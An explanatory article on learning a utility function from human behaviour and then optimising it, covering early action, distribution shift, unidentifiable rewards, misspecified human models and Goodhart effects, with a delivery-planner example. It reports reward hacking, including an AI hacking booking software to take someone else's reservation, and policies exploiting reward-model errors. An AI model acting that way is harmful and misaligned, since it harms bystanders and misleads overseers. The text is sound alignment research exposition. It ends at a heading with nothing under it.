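# Learning a utility function and then optimising it: how it fails through early action, distribution shift and local minima

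## What it means to learn a utility function and then optimise it

Ambitious value learning is a proposal for setting the goal of an advanced AI system. The system's designers would have a learning process infer the goal from human behaviour rather than write it by hand. The result would be a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that people want more. The AI would then choose the actions that lead to the highest number. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described the proposal in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) and named three problems likely to arise in practice. The AI may act on the function before the learning is finished. The world may change so that the function no longer fits it. And the learning process, or the AI's own search for good actions, may stop at a mediocre answer because every small change makes that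 answer worse. Shah set all three aside by assuming unlimited data and computing power, which no real system has.

The general idea is older than Shah's post. The reference entry *Value learning* traces it to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* and describes a learner that considers many possible sets of values, each weighted by its likelihood. In early 2019, *Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2019), an announcement for a Cambridge reading group, called the ambitious version the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety. It also correctly presented Shah as a challenger of that agenda. Although his post is the standard statement of the proposal, Shah told one of its readers that he would argue ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

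### The proposal

Shah treats ambitious value learning as an answer to the specification problem, the problem of defining the behaviour that people would want from an AI system. A definition can be exact even if no computer could carry it out. For example, the best move in a chess position can be defined as the move that a search through every possible continuation would pick. Shah allows definitions that require infinite computing power or endless questions to a human, as long as they settle in principle what the AI should do.

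Shah also assumes that the AI has an explicit utility function, a component that an engineer could point to, and maximises its expected value. The function may take as input the whole history of the world, not just its present state. Two pieces of theory usually support this design. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that anyone whose choices among gambles obey a few consistency axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises expected reward, though no computer could run it. Shah mentions both but relies on neither. He assumes the design "by fiat" to see where it leads, and in the second part of his series, *Value Learning*, he returns to the question of whether an AI needs a utility function at all.

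The case for learning the utility function is that hand-written goals tend to contain small errors, which can produce bad results, whereas machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space when it has data. One reader objected under the post that this only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to specify where in the data the human is and how choices reveal goals, and either specification can be wrong. Shah agreed with most of this and said his next posts would make nearly the same points.

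The word "ambitious" refers to the standard of success. Much work on learning from behaviour aims at imitation, and an imitator can at best match the person it copies. Shah's version aims to learn a function that captures what people care about, so that an AI more capable than they are can use it to make the world better for them than they could themselves. To do this, the learner has to separate what people wanted from what they did, which requires a model of the mistakes people make.

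U* is the true utility function, which ranks outcomes as the people concerned would want them ranked, and Û is the learning process's current estimate of it. Whether U* exists is open to dispute, since people's choices often contradict each other. Shah answered that one could in theory rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. A commenter found this no clearer than the original phrase, because "best" already assumes the standard in question, and Shah conceded that he was speaking normatively. The three practical failures depend little on how this dispute is resolved. They require only that some results are better than others by people's own standards and that Û ranks some of them in the wrong order.

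### A delivery planner

Take a town whose parcels travel under the direction of a planning program. Let d be the number of parcels delivered, in hundreds, and n the number of noisy night runs. The town's true utility is

U* = d − 2n.

One noisy night run harms the town as much as two hundred delivered parcels benefit it. The town's utility is therefore U = d − 2n, where d is the number of parcels delivered, in hundreds, and n is the number of night runs. Plan A delivers 1,000 parcels by day and scores 10. Plan B delivers 1,300 with the help of two night runs and scores 13 − 4 = 9, so the town is better off with plan A. But the planner has only an estimate of U. If that estimate is Û = d − n, which gives night runs half their true weight, plan B scores 11 against 10 for plan A, and the planner chooses plan B.

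Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and feedback, uses a related vocabulary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the standard set-up, a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a rule for how actions change states, a distribution over starting states, a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. The system looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects as much total reward as possible.

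A reward function scores each step, while a utility function ranks whole outcomes or histories. In the delivery town, the planner can receive a reward of d − 2n each day, and the sum of these rewards ranks whole months. But if the town minds a third noisy night in a row more than a first, a reward based on each day alone can't reproduce the town's ranking, because the right reward for tonight depends on the two nights before. Shah thinks it doesn't matter which kind of function is used as long as both can depend on history, though he notes that rewards in practice usually depend only on the current state.

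A utility function in Shah's sense also differs from a reward function in a less formal way, because it should contain only what people want for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, whether hand-written or learned, often mix people's ends with their beliefs about how to reach them. If townspeople reward the planner for vans that leave the depot on time, they do so because punctual vans usually mean delivered parcels, and punctuality itself does not appear in U*.

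### How behaviour becomes a function

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Sun and van der Schaar contrast it with imitation learning, which copies the behaviour without inferring its purpose. A program that imitates the town's human dispatcher reproduces her habit of sending two vans down the same street, while one that has inferred her goal can drop the habit.

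Many current systems learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar give the practical reason: people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and data of this kind can train a system that outperforms its teachers. To turn comparisons into numbers, developers mostly use a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers option a to option b as

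P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b)))).

If the two options are equally good, the chance of picking either one is one half. A gap of one point raises the chance of picking the better option to about 73 per cent, and a gap of three points raises it to about 95 per cent. On this account, people make errors, but fewer when more depends on the answer.

Suppose townspeople compare plans A and B a hundred times and choose A 73 times. The learner is given the weight on parcels, one point per hundred, and has to estimate w, the weight on night runs. Plan A scores 10 and plan B scores 13 − 2w, so the gap is 2w − 3. Training adjusts w until the observed choices are as probable as possible, which here means until the formula gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing A. That happens when the gap is almost exactly 1, so w comes out very close to 2, the true value. With w = 1, the formula would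 have predicted only 27 choices of A.

The calculation succeeds because the model of human error was right. Bradley and Terry's formula assumes that errors are random and that their frequency depends only on the gap in utility. If the people who answer all live far from the depot and sleep through the night runs, their choices are biased, and the learner cannot distinguish that bias from a preference. It will return a smaller w with full confidence, and collecting more answers from the same people will not correct the error.

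### What unlimited data and computing power take away

Shah's idealisation is stronger than the phrase "as much compute and data as desired" suggests. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked him whether "data" included more than questions to people and records of their past behaviour. Shah confirmed that it did. The learner may place a person in a simulated environment of any complexity, with false memories of the life that led there, and watch what the person does.

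Under that assumption nobody has a reason to act early, because waiting does no harm and data never run out. The AI can wait to optimise Û until it has converged, meaning that further data of the same kind would no longer change it in ways that matter for choice. The assumption also removes distribution shift, a difference between the situations the function was learned from and those in which the AI uses it, because the learner can simulate every situation that might arise, including those the AI's own actions would create. Records of real behaviour would not remove it, which was the point of Dai's question. He went on to object that people with different life experiences may end up with different values.

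A local minimum is a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere; in maximisation problems it is called a local optimum. Real learning algorithms can get stuck in local minima because they improve a candidate by small steps. With unlimited computing power, the learner could instead test every candidate function against the data, and the AI could score every possible plan. The AI could still choose badly, however, if it mispredicted what a plan would do. Shah accordingly equates perfect maximisation with infinite compute plus a perfect model of the environment.

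Even under these generous assumptions, many utility functions can fit unlimited behaviour equally well, and the wrong one may be worthless. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah described experiments in which a learned reward and a learned model of planning together reproduced the right behaviour, yet optimising the learned reward earned roughly zero on average.

### From human data to a changed world

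Without the idealisation, the proposal is a series of steps that happen over time. People supply data by acting or by comparing plans. A learning process fits Û to the data. An optimiser searches for the plan with the highest Û, and the vans carry it out. The town changes in response, so the next data people supply come from the changed town.

The system acts too early when the learner hands its function to the optimiser before asking enough questions. In its first month, the delivery company might have asked only about plans that differ in the number of parcels. The answers then contain no information about noise, so the fitted function is Û = d, and the optimiser schedules vans throughout the night. A second month of questions would have corrected the function, but the vans are already running by then.

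Distribution shift occurs later, when Û scores situations that were not in the data. Some of these result from outside changes, such as parcel volume tripling in December. The planner creates others. Townspeople have compared plans with no night runs to plans with two, but a planner that searches widely may propose fifteen, and Û's value for fifteen is an extrapolation beyond anything people were asked about. The harder the optimiser searches, the more its plans tend to differ from the ones people judged. Waiting for Û to converge does not prevent this, because Û can converge on the old data and still be wrong about the new plans.

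Local minima can cause problems during both learning and optimisation. During learning, the fitting procedure may settle on a function that fits the comparisons tolerably and miss one that fits them better. During optimisation, a planner that changes one van's route at a time may never find a better timetable that works only if every van moves to a different depot at once, so the town may get a poor plan even if Û is flawless.

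New data goes back to the learner and can repair many mistakes. Residents who complain about the first noisy week, for example, give the learner information it lacked. But this works only if the learner is still learning and the harm already done is reversible.

Designs differ in whether the AI keeps learning after it begins to act. In the simplest reading of the proposal, it learns first and acts afterwards, and Û stays fixed once it begins to act. Much engineering work on shared control of robots has the same structure: the system first predicts the user's goal with high probability, then assists with that goal alone. The alternative is to learn and act at once, which is formally modelled as an assistance game. A human and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, but at the start only the human knows what it is. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*,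 built such an assistant for constructing houses in the video game Minecraft. In one case it made the walls too tall. The human player broke one of the surplus blocks, and the assistant responded by breaking the others. A machine with a fixed estimate of the goal that included the taller walls would have had reason to put the block back.

A machine that learns its utility function on the job will routinely act before it has finished learning. The danger of early action therefore remains, and avoiding harm depends on how the machine behaves while it is unsure.

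### How reward-model training differs

Much of the experimental evidence on learned objectives comes from language models, and developers train these by a method that resembles the proposal without being an instance of it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lays out the usual stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on human demonstrations and keep a frozen copy as a reference. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a single score. In the last stage they adjust the language model, now in the role of the policy π, so as to maximise

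E[Û(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y the policy's response, and E the average over both. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference copy, and β sets the price of moving.

The penalty is needed because Û is unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if training maximised the learned reward alone, the policy might exploit the reward model's errors. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), such errors are to be expected on responses unlike the starting model's, because the annotators' pairs come from that model. The penalty therefore keeps the policy near the kind of response that the reward model has seen. Developers can also repeat the process, refining the reward model with the updated policy and fresh human feedback (*Deep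 Learning for Physicists*, 2026). The method then falls between learning first and learning while acting, because Û is fixed during each round and revised before the next.

In Shah's proposal, the AI consults Û whenever it makes a choice. In standard language model training, the reward model instead shapes the policy's weights, and the developers can then deploy the policy without it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as moving part of the decision rule into the weights, so that no external decision layer makes the choice.

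The resulting policy need not contain anything like Û. Alex Turner argues this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), but only for model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the common training algorithm PPO. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose the delivery company had trained its planner this way, with d − 2n as the reward. The planner might have learned only to keep vans in the depot after ten o'clock. If the company then bought silent electric vans, a planner that explicitly maximises d − 2n would send them out after ten, since n counts only noisy runs, but the trained planner might keep them parked.

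Researchers disagree about how far Turner's argument reaches. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's opposing view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more agnostic. In a 2025 post on what it calls the behavioral selection model, it argues that quite different motivations would all produce behaviour that training rewards, so knowing the reward is not enough to determine which of them a system has. This agnostic position seems the safest on present evidence.

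Experiments on reward-model training therefore bear on ambitious value learning only by analogy. Both methods fit a score to human data and then optimise for that score, so findings about how errors in Û affect the result of optimisation carry over fairly directly. Findings about what a trained policy does in a new setting carry over less well, because they may reflect behaviour the policy learned in training and have little to do with Û. The closest match is a simpler technique that Sun and van der Schaar also describe, in which the reward model stays in use after training. The language model drafts several responses, the reward model scores them, and the system discards the low-scoring ones. If the system keeps only the top-scoring draft, it maximises an explicit learned function when it chooses, as Shah's AI would, but it chooses among a handful of drafts rather than every course of action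 open to it.

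## When a learned utility function has converged, and on what

Whichever design developers choose, they have to decide when Û is ready for use. The natural sign is that Û has converged, which they can check by seeing whether new data still change it. But Û may have converged to a single function or to a set of functions that fit the data equally well, and U* may or may not belong to that set. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse raises this issue by asking whether developers who ran reinforcement learning from human feedback forever would be certain to end up with a good reward function.

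### Updating on comparisons

A Bayesian learner keeps a list of candidate functions and gives each a probability. When people answer a question, the learner revises the probabilities by the rule

P(U | data) ∝ P(data | U) · P(U).

P(U) is the candidate's probability before the answer, and P(data | U) is how probable the answer would be if U were the true function. The revised probabilities together form the posterior. With only two candidates, odds are easier to use. The new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the two candidates.

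Suppose the delivery planner has two candidate utility functions. Candidate A is d − 2n, the town's true function, and candidate B is d, which ignores noise. (These letters don't refer to the two plans compared earlier.) The designers initially give B a probability of 0.7, so the odds of A are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43.

If every plan that residents see has n = 0, both candidates give each plan the same score and each answer the same probability. The ratio of those probabilities is therefore 1, and the probability of B is still 0.7 after a million answers. A designer who checked only whether the estimate was changing would find it stable from the first day.

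Suppose residents now compare 500 parcels and no night runs, written (5, 0), with 600 parcels and one night run, (6, 1). Candidate A scores these plans 5 and 4, and candidate B scores them 5 and 6. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a resident chooses the quiet plan with probability 73 per cent if A is true and 27 per cent if B is true. The ratio of these probabilities is e, about 2.72, so each choice of the quiet plan multiplies the odds of A by e, and each choice of the noisy plan divides them by e. Once the quiet plan is four choices ahead, the odds of A have grown by a factor of e⁴, about 55, to 23 to 1, or a probability of about 96 per cent. If A is true, reaching that lead takes about nine answers on average.

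### Functions that the data cannot separate

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged in 2000, in the paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning, that more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), who recount this history in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward function with this ambiguity partially identifiable. An extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

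Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function would leave no trace in unlimited data. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is a simple case, because it preserves the ranking of all policies. Potential shaping is less obvious. It turns a reward R into

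R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the action a leads from state s to state s′, γ is the discount factor, and Φ assigns any number to each state. In the delivery town, this would mean paying a van for entering a district and charging it the same amount for leaving. The factor γ allows for the charge coming one step later. Along any route the payments and charges cancel, and only −Φ of the starting state remains. Since that amount is the same for every plan that begins there, no plan gains on any other.

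Another change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action. Suppose a night run wakes the street half the time. One reward function may subtract 2 points for every run, while another may subtract 4 points when the run wakes the street and nothing when it doesn't. The average deduction is 2 points either way, so the same timetable is best under both functions. Skalse and his co-authors call this change S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state.

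What remains open depends on the kind of data:

| Unlimited data of this kind | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| The policy of a perfect optimiser | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of an optimiser that errs at random, at a known rate | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Comparisons of stretches of behaviour, with Bradley–Terry errors | Only the reward for transitions that can't happen |
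| The same comparisons without errors | The scale of the rewards, the reward for impossible transitions, and in some environments more |

The last two rows show that comparisons with errors leave less ambiguity than perfect answers do, because the frequency of errors shows how strongly people prefer one plan to the other. Suppose the learner has to estimate the weight w on night runs from a resident's choices between (5, 0) and (6, 1). A resident who never errs picks the quiet plan whenever w is above 1, so weights of 1.1 and 20 produce identical answers however often the learner repeats the question. A resident who errs at the Bradley–Terry rate picks it 73 per cent of the time if w is 2 and almost always if w is 20. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage relies heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form and on the data being unlimited.

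Leftover ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the functions that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. Data with n = 0 are good enough for a planner that may only send vans out by day, but not once the timetable includes nights. Most of the data sources in the paper suffice for computing an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data. Comparisons without errors are an exception, because a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine how to choose between gambles. An optimiser that misses the best policy also needs more information, since two functions can agree on the best policy and rank the others differently.

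The test becomes much harder to pass when the environment changes. If the company buys quieter vans that wake the street one night in ten, the function that subtracts 2 points for every run still subtracts 2, but the one that subtracts 4 points for waking the street now subtracts 0.4 on average. No record of the dispatcher's choices with the old vans, however long, could have distinguished the two functions. Residents' comparisons could have, if they had compared a night run that woke the street with one that didn't. A theorem in the same paper generalises the example for learners that observe only behaviour. For any values assigned to the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, there is a reward function that gives those actions exactly those values and fits the old behaviour as well as the true one does. The result assumes that rewards can depend on the next state, as they do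 here. Such a learner needs to observe behaviour in several environments. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining data from several environments reduces the ambiguity. In the town, a few weeks of records with the new vans would distinguish the two functions.

### How much data the learning needs

How quickly a learner approaches its final answer is a question of sample complexity, the number of observations that guarantees a given accuracy. One basic requirement is that the demonstrations show the expert in every situation she regularly meets. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) contains a short calculation of what this takes. If the expert visits S states, and each demonstration includes the rarest of them with probability p, then the chance that N demonstrations miss at least one state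 is no more than S(1 − p)^N. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(S/δ).

Suppose the town's dispatcher faces 200 kinds of situation, the rarest on one day in a hundred, and each recorded working day counts as one demonstration. About 830 days then give a 95 per cent chance of having seen them all. If the rarest situation comes up on one day in a thousand, it takes about 8,300 days, or nearly 23 years. The number of situations matters much less, because the number of days needed grows only with its logarithm.

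*Reward Compatibility* (2025) has a more pessimistic result for linear Markov decision processes, in which a limited set of features determines both the rewards and the way actions change states. If the learner knows only that the expert acts optimally and must learn what she does by observation, the worst case requires at least as many observations as there are states. The amount of data needed therefore doesn't depend on the number of features alone, because the features don't tie the expert's action in one state to her action in another.

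*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) avoids this dependence by linking the expert's actions across states. It fits a reward that is a weighted sum of known features and models the expert as optimising that reward with a fixed amount of randomness, so one set of weights predicts her behaviour in every state. After n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights is roughly proportional to d*/n, where d*, the effective dimension, reflects the number of features, how much the demonstrations vary, and how sharply the fit worsens when the weights are wrong. The mismatch between learned and demonstrated behaviour shrinks at the same rate, down to the mismatch that remains with the best weights. Earlier guarantees for the mismatch shrank only with the square root of n, so a tenfold improvement took a hundred times as many demonstrations, compared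 with ten times as many under the new result. The paper also proves that no method can beat the new rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor when actions have deterministic outcomes and the expert fits the model.

The guarantee's measure of error counts an error in a weight heavily only if changing that weight would noticeably worsen the fit. A weight that hardly affects the fit can therefore be far off while the measured error is small, and the guarantee needs more demonstrations before it applies as the fit becomes less sensitive to the weights. A weight that doesn't affect the fit at all stays unknown however many demonstrations there are, as the weight on night runs does in the delivery town while every available plan has n = 0. The paper is purely theoretical, and its authors say that experiments have yet to show how the results carry over to practical problems.

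For ambitious value learning, the harder assumption to meet is that the list of features is complete, since nobody has a complete list of what people care about. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do cover the case where no choice of weights reproduces the expert's behaviour. The estimate then still converges at the fast rate, but to the weights that fit that behaviour best.

### Converging on the wrong function

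Suppose the town's true function were d − 1.2n and the learner still had only candidates A and B. Residents would choose (5, 0) over (6, 1) about 55 per cent of the time, and a hundred typical answers would raise the probability of A above 99.9 per cent. The posterior would converge on A, even though A's weight on noise is two thirds too large. Bayes's rule only divides probability among the listed candidates, so the posterior cannot show that all of them are wrong.

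An error in the model of human choice can do more damage. Suppose that again only the residents who sleep through the night runs answer, and that they choose the noisy plan 73% of the time. The learner will then put the probability of A below one in a billion billion, even though A is what the town wants.

Steinhardt and Evans give an example in a post that Shah included in his *Value Learning* series. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by one unit, and the learner has to infer how much she values the result. One version of the learner assumes that she acts optimally apart from random errors. Such a person would do the task on the first day or never, because delay brings a small loss. After watching Alice wait for six days, this learner is very confident that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. A version that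 also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the present moment extra weight, never reaches that conclusion. On the last day Alice does the work, which shows that the first learner's confidence was misplaced. Its posterior then jumps back to about where it began, because under its assumptions only highly random behaviour can explain the whole sequence.

A learner's mistakes about what a person knows or can do have similar effects. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours infers that she wanted a walk. If the learner wrongly assumes she could have done something, it may infer that she strongly prefers not to do it. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, described the same difficulty with human feedback in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). A user asks an AI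 system for a table at a full restaurant, and the system hacks the booking software and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and approves. More approvals of this kind would only increase the reward model's confidence that the behaviour is good.

Researchers dispute how large these errors get. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed people choose optimally apart from random errors. Assuming the wrong kind of error hurt the inference far more than the biases themselves. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further off, and the learner infers that the two are worth about the same.

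Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They proved that a tiny error in the model of the human can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, but their proof constructs a person whose behaviour deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data set, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also showed that, under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average KL divergence between the real person's choices and the modelled ones, so better models of people would steadily lower the limit on the error. The condition is roughly that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this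 condition.

The experiments supported the hopeful view. The researchers simulated people in small grid mazes who underestimated the chance of slipping or thought too little about the future. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the learner's model in steps from near-optimal play towards the way these people played, the error in the inferred reward fell.

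Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less reassuring. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor can allow an inferred reward function that is nearly unrelated to the true one. Potential shaping explains why. Let the learner assume a discount factor γ₁ while the person actually uses γ₂. The learner can't distinguish R from R + γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and this second function equals

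R + [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets makes no difference to a person who discounts by γ₂, but the last term does, because it is a real reward for reaching certain states. This term can be large even when the discount factors are as close as 0.99 and 0.98, because Φ can be any size. If Φ is 1,000 for some state, the term is worth 10 points there, as much as the whole daytime plan was worth to the town. A small error in the assumed effects of actions causes the same problem. A wrong assumption about how often people err is harmless in this analysis, since it only rescales the inferred function.

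Skalse and Abate also object to the assumptions behind the optimistic bound. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and they leave open how often the smoothness condition holds. Much of the disagreement depends on how many functions the learner may consider. In the mazes and in Lunar Lander, the unknown was a single number, the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, which ruled out a huge Φ. Ambitious value learning has to search a vast space of functions, where the pessimistic theorems apply. These theorems describe worst cases, and neither paper measures how often a learner with that much freedom would reach one. Restricting the candidates would help, as Skalse and Abate note, but the designer must then be sure that the true function is still among them.

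A learner that infers both people's values and their pattern of error from the same behaviour needs some assumption about how people choose that comes from outside the data. Skalse and Abate report a 2018 theoretical result by Armstrong and Mindermann that such a learner, if it prefers simple explanations, always has degenerate solutions available. For example, a dispatcher who maximises d − 2n acts exactly like one who perversely minimises 2n − d. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the errors and the reward in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

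### What a designer can observe

Nobody can observe U* directly, so a designer has to judge Û by other signs, and stability is a poor sign that Û is correct. In the delivery town, the posterior stayed at 0.7 for B because the questions were uninformative. The first learner grew more confident in its judgement of Alice for six days because its model of her was wrong. Reward models for language systems provide even less information, because training normally returns one fitted function, not a set of alternatives with their probabilities.

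A more common check is held-out error. The developers set some human answers aside, train on the rest, and count how often the learned function correctly predicts the answers they set aside. Suppose the delivery company sets aside 1,000 comparisons, of which ten compare (5, 0) with (6, 1) and the rest concern daytime plans. Candidates A and B make identical predictions on the 990 daytime comparisons. On the other ten, residents choose the quiet plan about seven times, so A is wrong about three times and B about seven. B ignores noise altogether, yet makes only about four more errors in 1,000 than A. Even the true function will mispredict many of the daytime answers, because people choose almost at random between plans of nearly equal value, so a difference of four is easy to overlook.

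Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case in which the evidence is a person's behaviour. Someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she loves boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A learner that identifies the goal could do better, but a few small mistakes about how she pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99 per cent, and the wrong account of her values would then score higher on prediction. They think it reasonable to object that the correct account would eventually predict better because it would also capture finer details, such as how she goes about the task. But they point out that in language modelling, simple statistics of word sequences had long outperformed models built on grammatical trees.

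A more informative check would ask people questions on which functions with similar held-out error disagree. The delivery company, for example, would ask about night runs before sending any van out at night. This check can only reveal disagreements between functions that the designer has thought to compare. If they all share the same wrong assumption about how residents choose, they may all agree, and the check will miss the error.

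## What optimising an unfinished estimate does

Developers can't observe U*, so they will usually start to optimise Û while it still contains errors. The average size of those errors is a poor predictor of the harm they do. An optimiser looks for the plan with the highest Û, and a plan can score highly either because it is good or because Û overestimates its value. The more plans the optimiser considers, the more overestimated ones it finds, so the plan it picks is usually worse than its score suggests, even if Û is right on average.

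### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the delivery company draws up 100 timetables. Their true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the planner's estimate of each is its true value plus an independent error, also standard normal. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51. The estimates have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of the winning estimate is error, and the chosen timetable's true value averages about 1.77. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimiser's curse.

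Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If true values and errors are independent and normal, with averages of zero, then

E[U* | Û = u] = u · Var(U*) / (Var(U*) + Var(error)).

This effect is called regressional Goodhart, a term from a 2018 taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

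With 10,000 timetables instead of 100, the highest estimate averages about 5.45 and its true value about 2.72. The gap between the two has grown by more than half, but the town has a better timetable. Under these assumptions a wider search always helps. The curse leads to bad choices when the planner compares the highest-scoring timetable with an option whose value is known more exactly. If the company knows that its current timetable is worth 2, a planner searching 100 alternatives will usually replace it with one that, on average, scores 3.55 and is worth 1.77.

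Unequal errors make the problem worse. Suppose 50 of the timetables are variations on old ones, which the planner scores with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and the other 50 are new designs, which it scores with an error of standard deviation 3. On average, the top-scoring familiar timetable scores 2.5 and has a true value of 2.0, while the top-scoring new design scores 7.1 and has a true value of 0.7, so the planner picks a new design almost every time. If it instead shrank its estimates according to the formula, multiplying those for new designs by 1/10 and those for familiar timetables by 4/5, it would nearly always pick a familiar timetable.

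A Bayesian learner does this shrinking automatically when it averages over its posterior. If its prior and its model of human choice are correct, the plan it picks is worth what it predicts on average. This is not guaranteed if the model of human choice is wrong. A single fitted reward model doesn't provide the multipliers a developer would need to shrink its estimates.

### Errors with heavy tails

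Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but much more common under a heavy-tailed one, where the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that heavy-tailed errors can make optimisation useless even when a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

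Suppose the chance of a starting policy's response scoring above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy produces such responses one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is at least about 10 points higher, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.15 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Always taking the higher-scoring of two drafts from the starting policy would give a larger divergence, about 0.19 nats. If the new policy instead aimed for scores above a million, one time in 100,000, it would gain at least as much with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Aiming for still higher scores, proportionally less often, keeps the gain and brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. With an exponential tail, where the chance of scoring above t is e^(−t), the same 10-point gain requires a divergence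 of about 10 nats at either threshold.

If the extreme scores come from errors in Û, U* barely increases. The policy behaves as before in all but a few cases, and in those few it produces something that Û wildly overrates. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they also proved that relaxing the KL penalty raises U* without bound if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit.

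The result doesn't depend on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also considered an optimiser that picks at random among options scoring above a threshold. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, then as the threshold rises, the expected true value returns to that of an option picked without regard to score. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, one extreme value usually accounts for nearly all of it. Here the extreme value is almost certainly the error, given the proof's assumption that true values have a much lighter tail.

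The evidence on whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used the larger model to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from its starting point and gain less than 0.03 points. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The theorem also states only that bad policies exist. The researchers think that training with a fixed penalty would more likely end with both the score and the divergence growing, and possibly U* as well.

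Independence is the less plausible condition. In one of their examples, quality estimates for timetables within one standard deviation of average have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and estimates for all other timetables have no error. Every estimate is right on average, and no distribution has a heavy tail. But a very high score is far more likely to belong to an ordinary timetable with a large positive error than to an excellent one, so beyond a certain point, raising the threshold no longer selects better timetables.

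### A true score that rises and then falls

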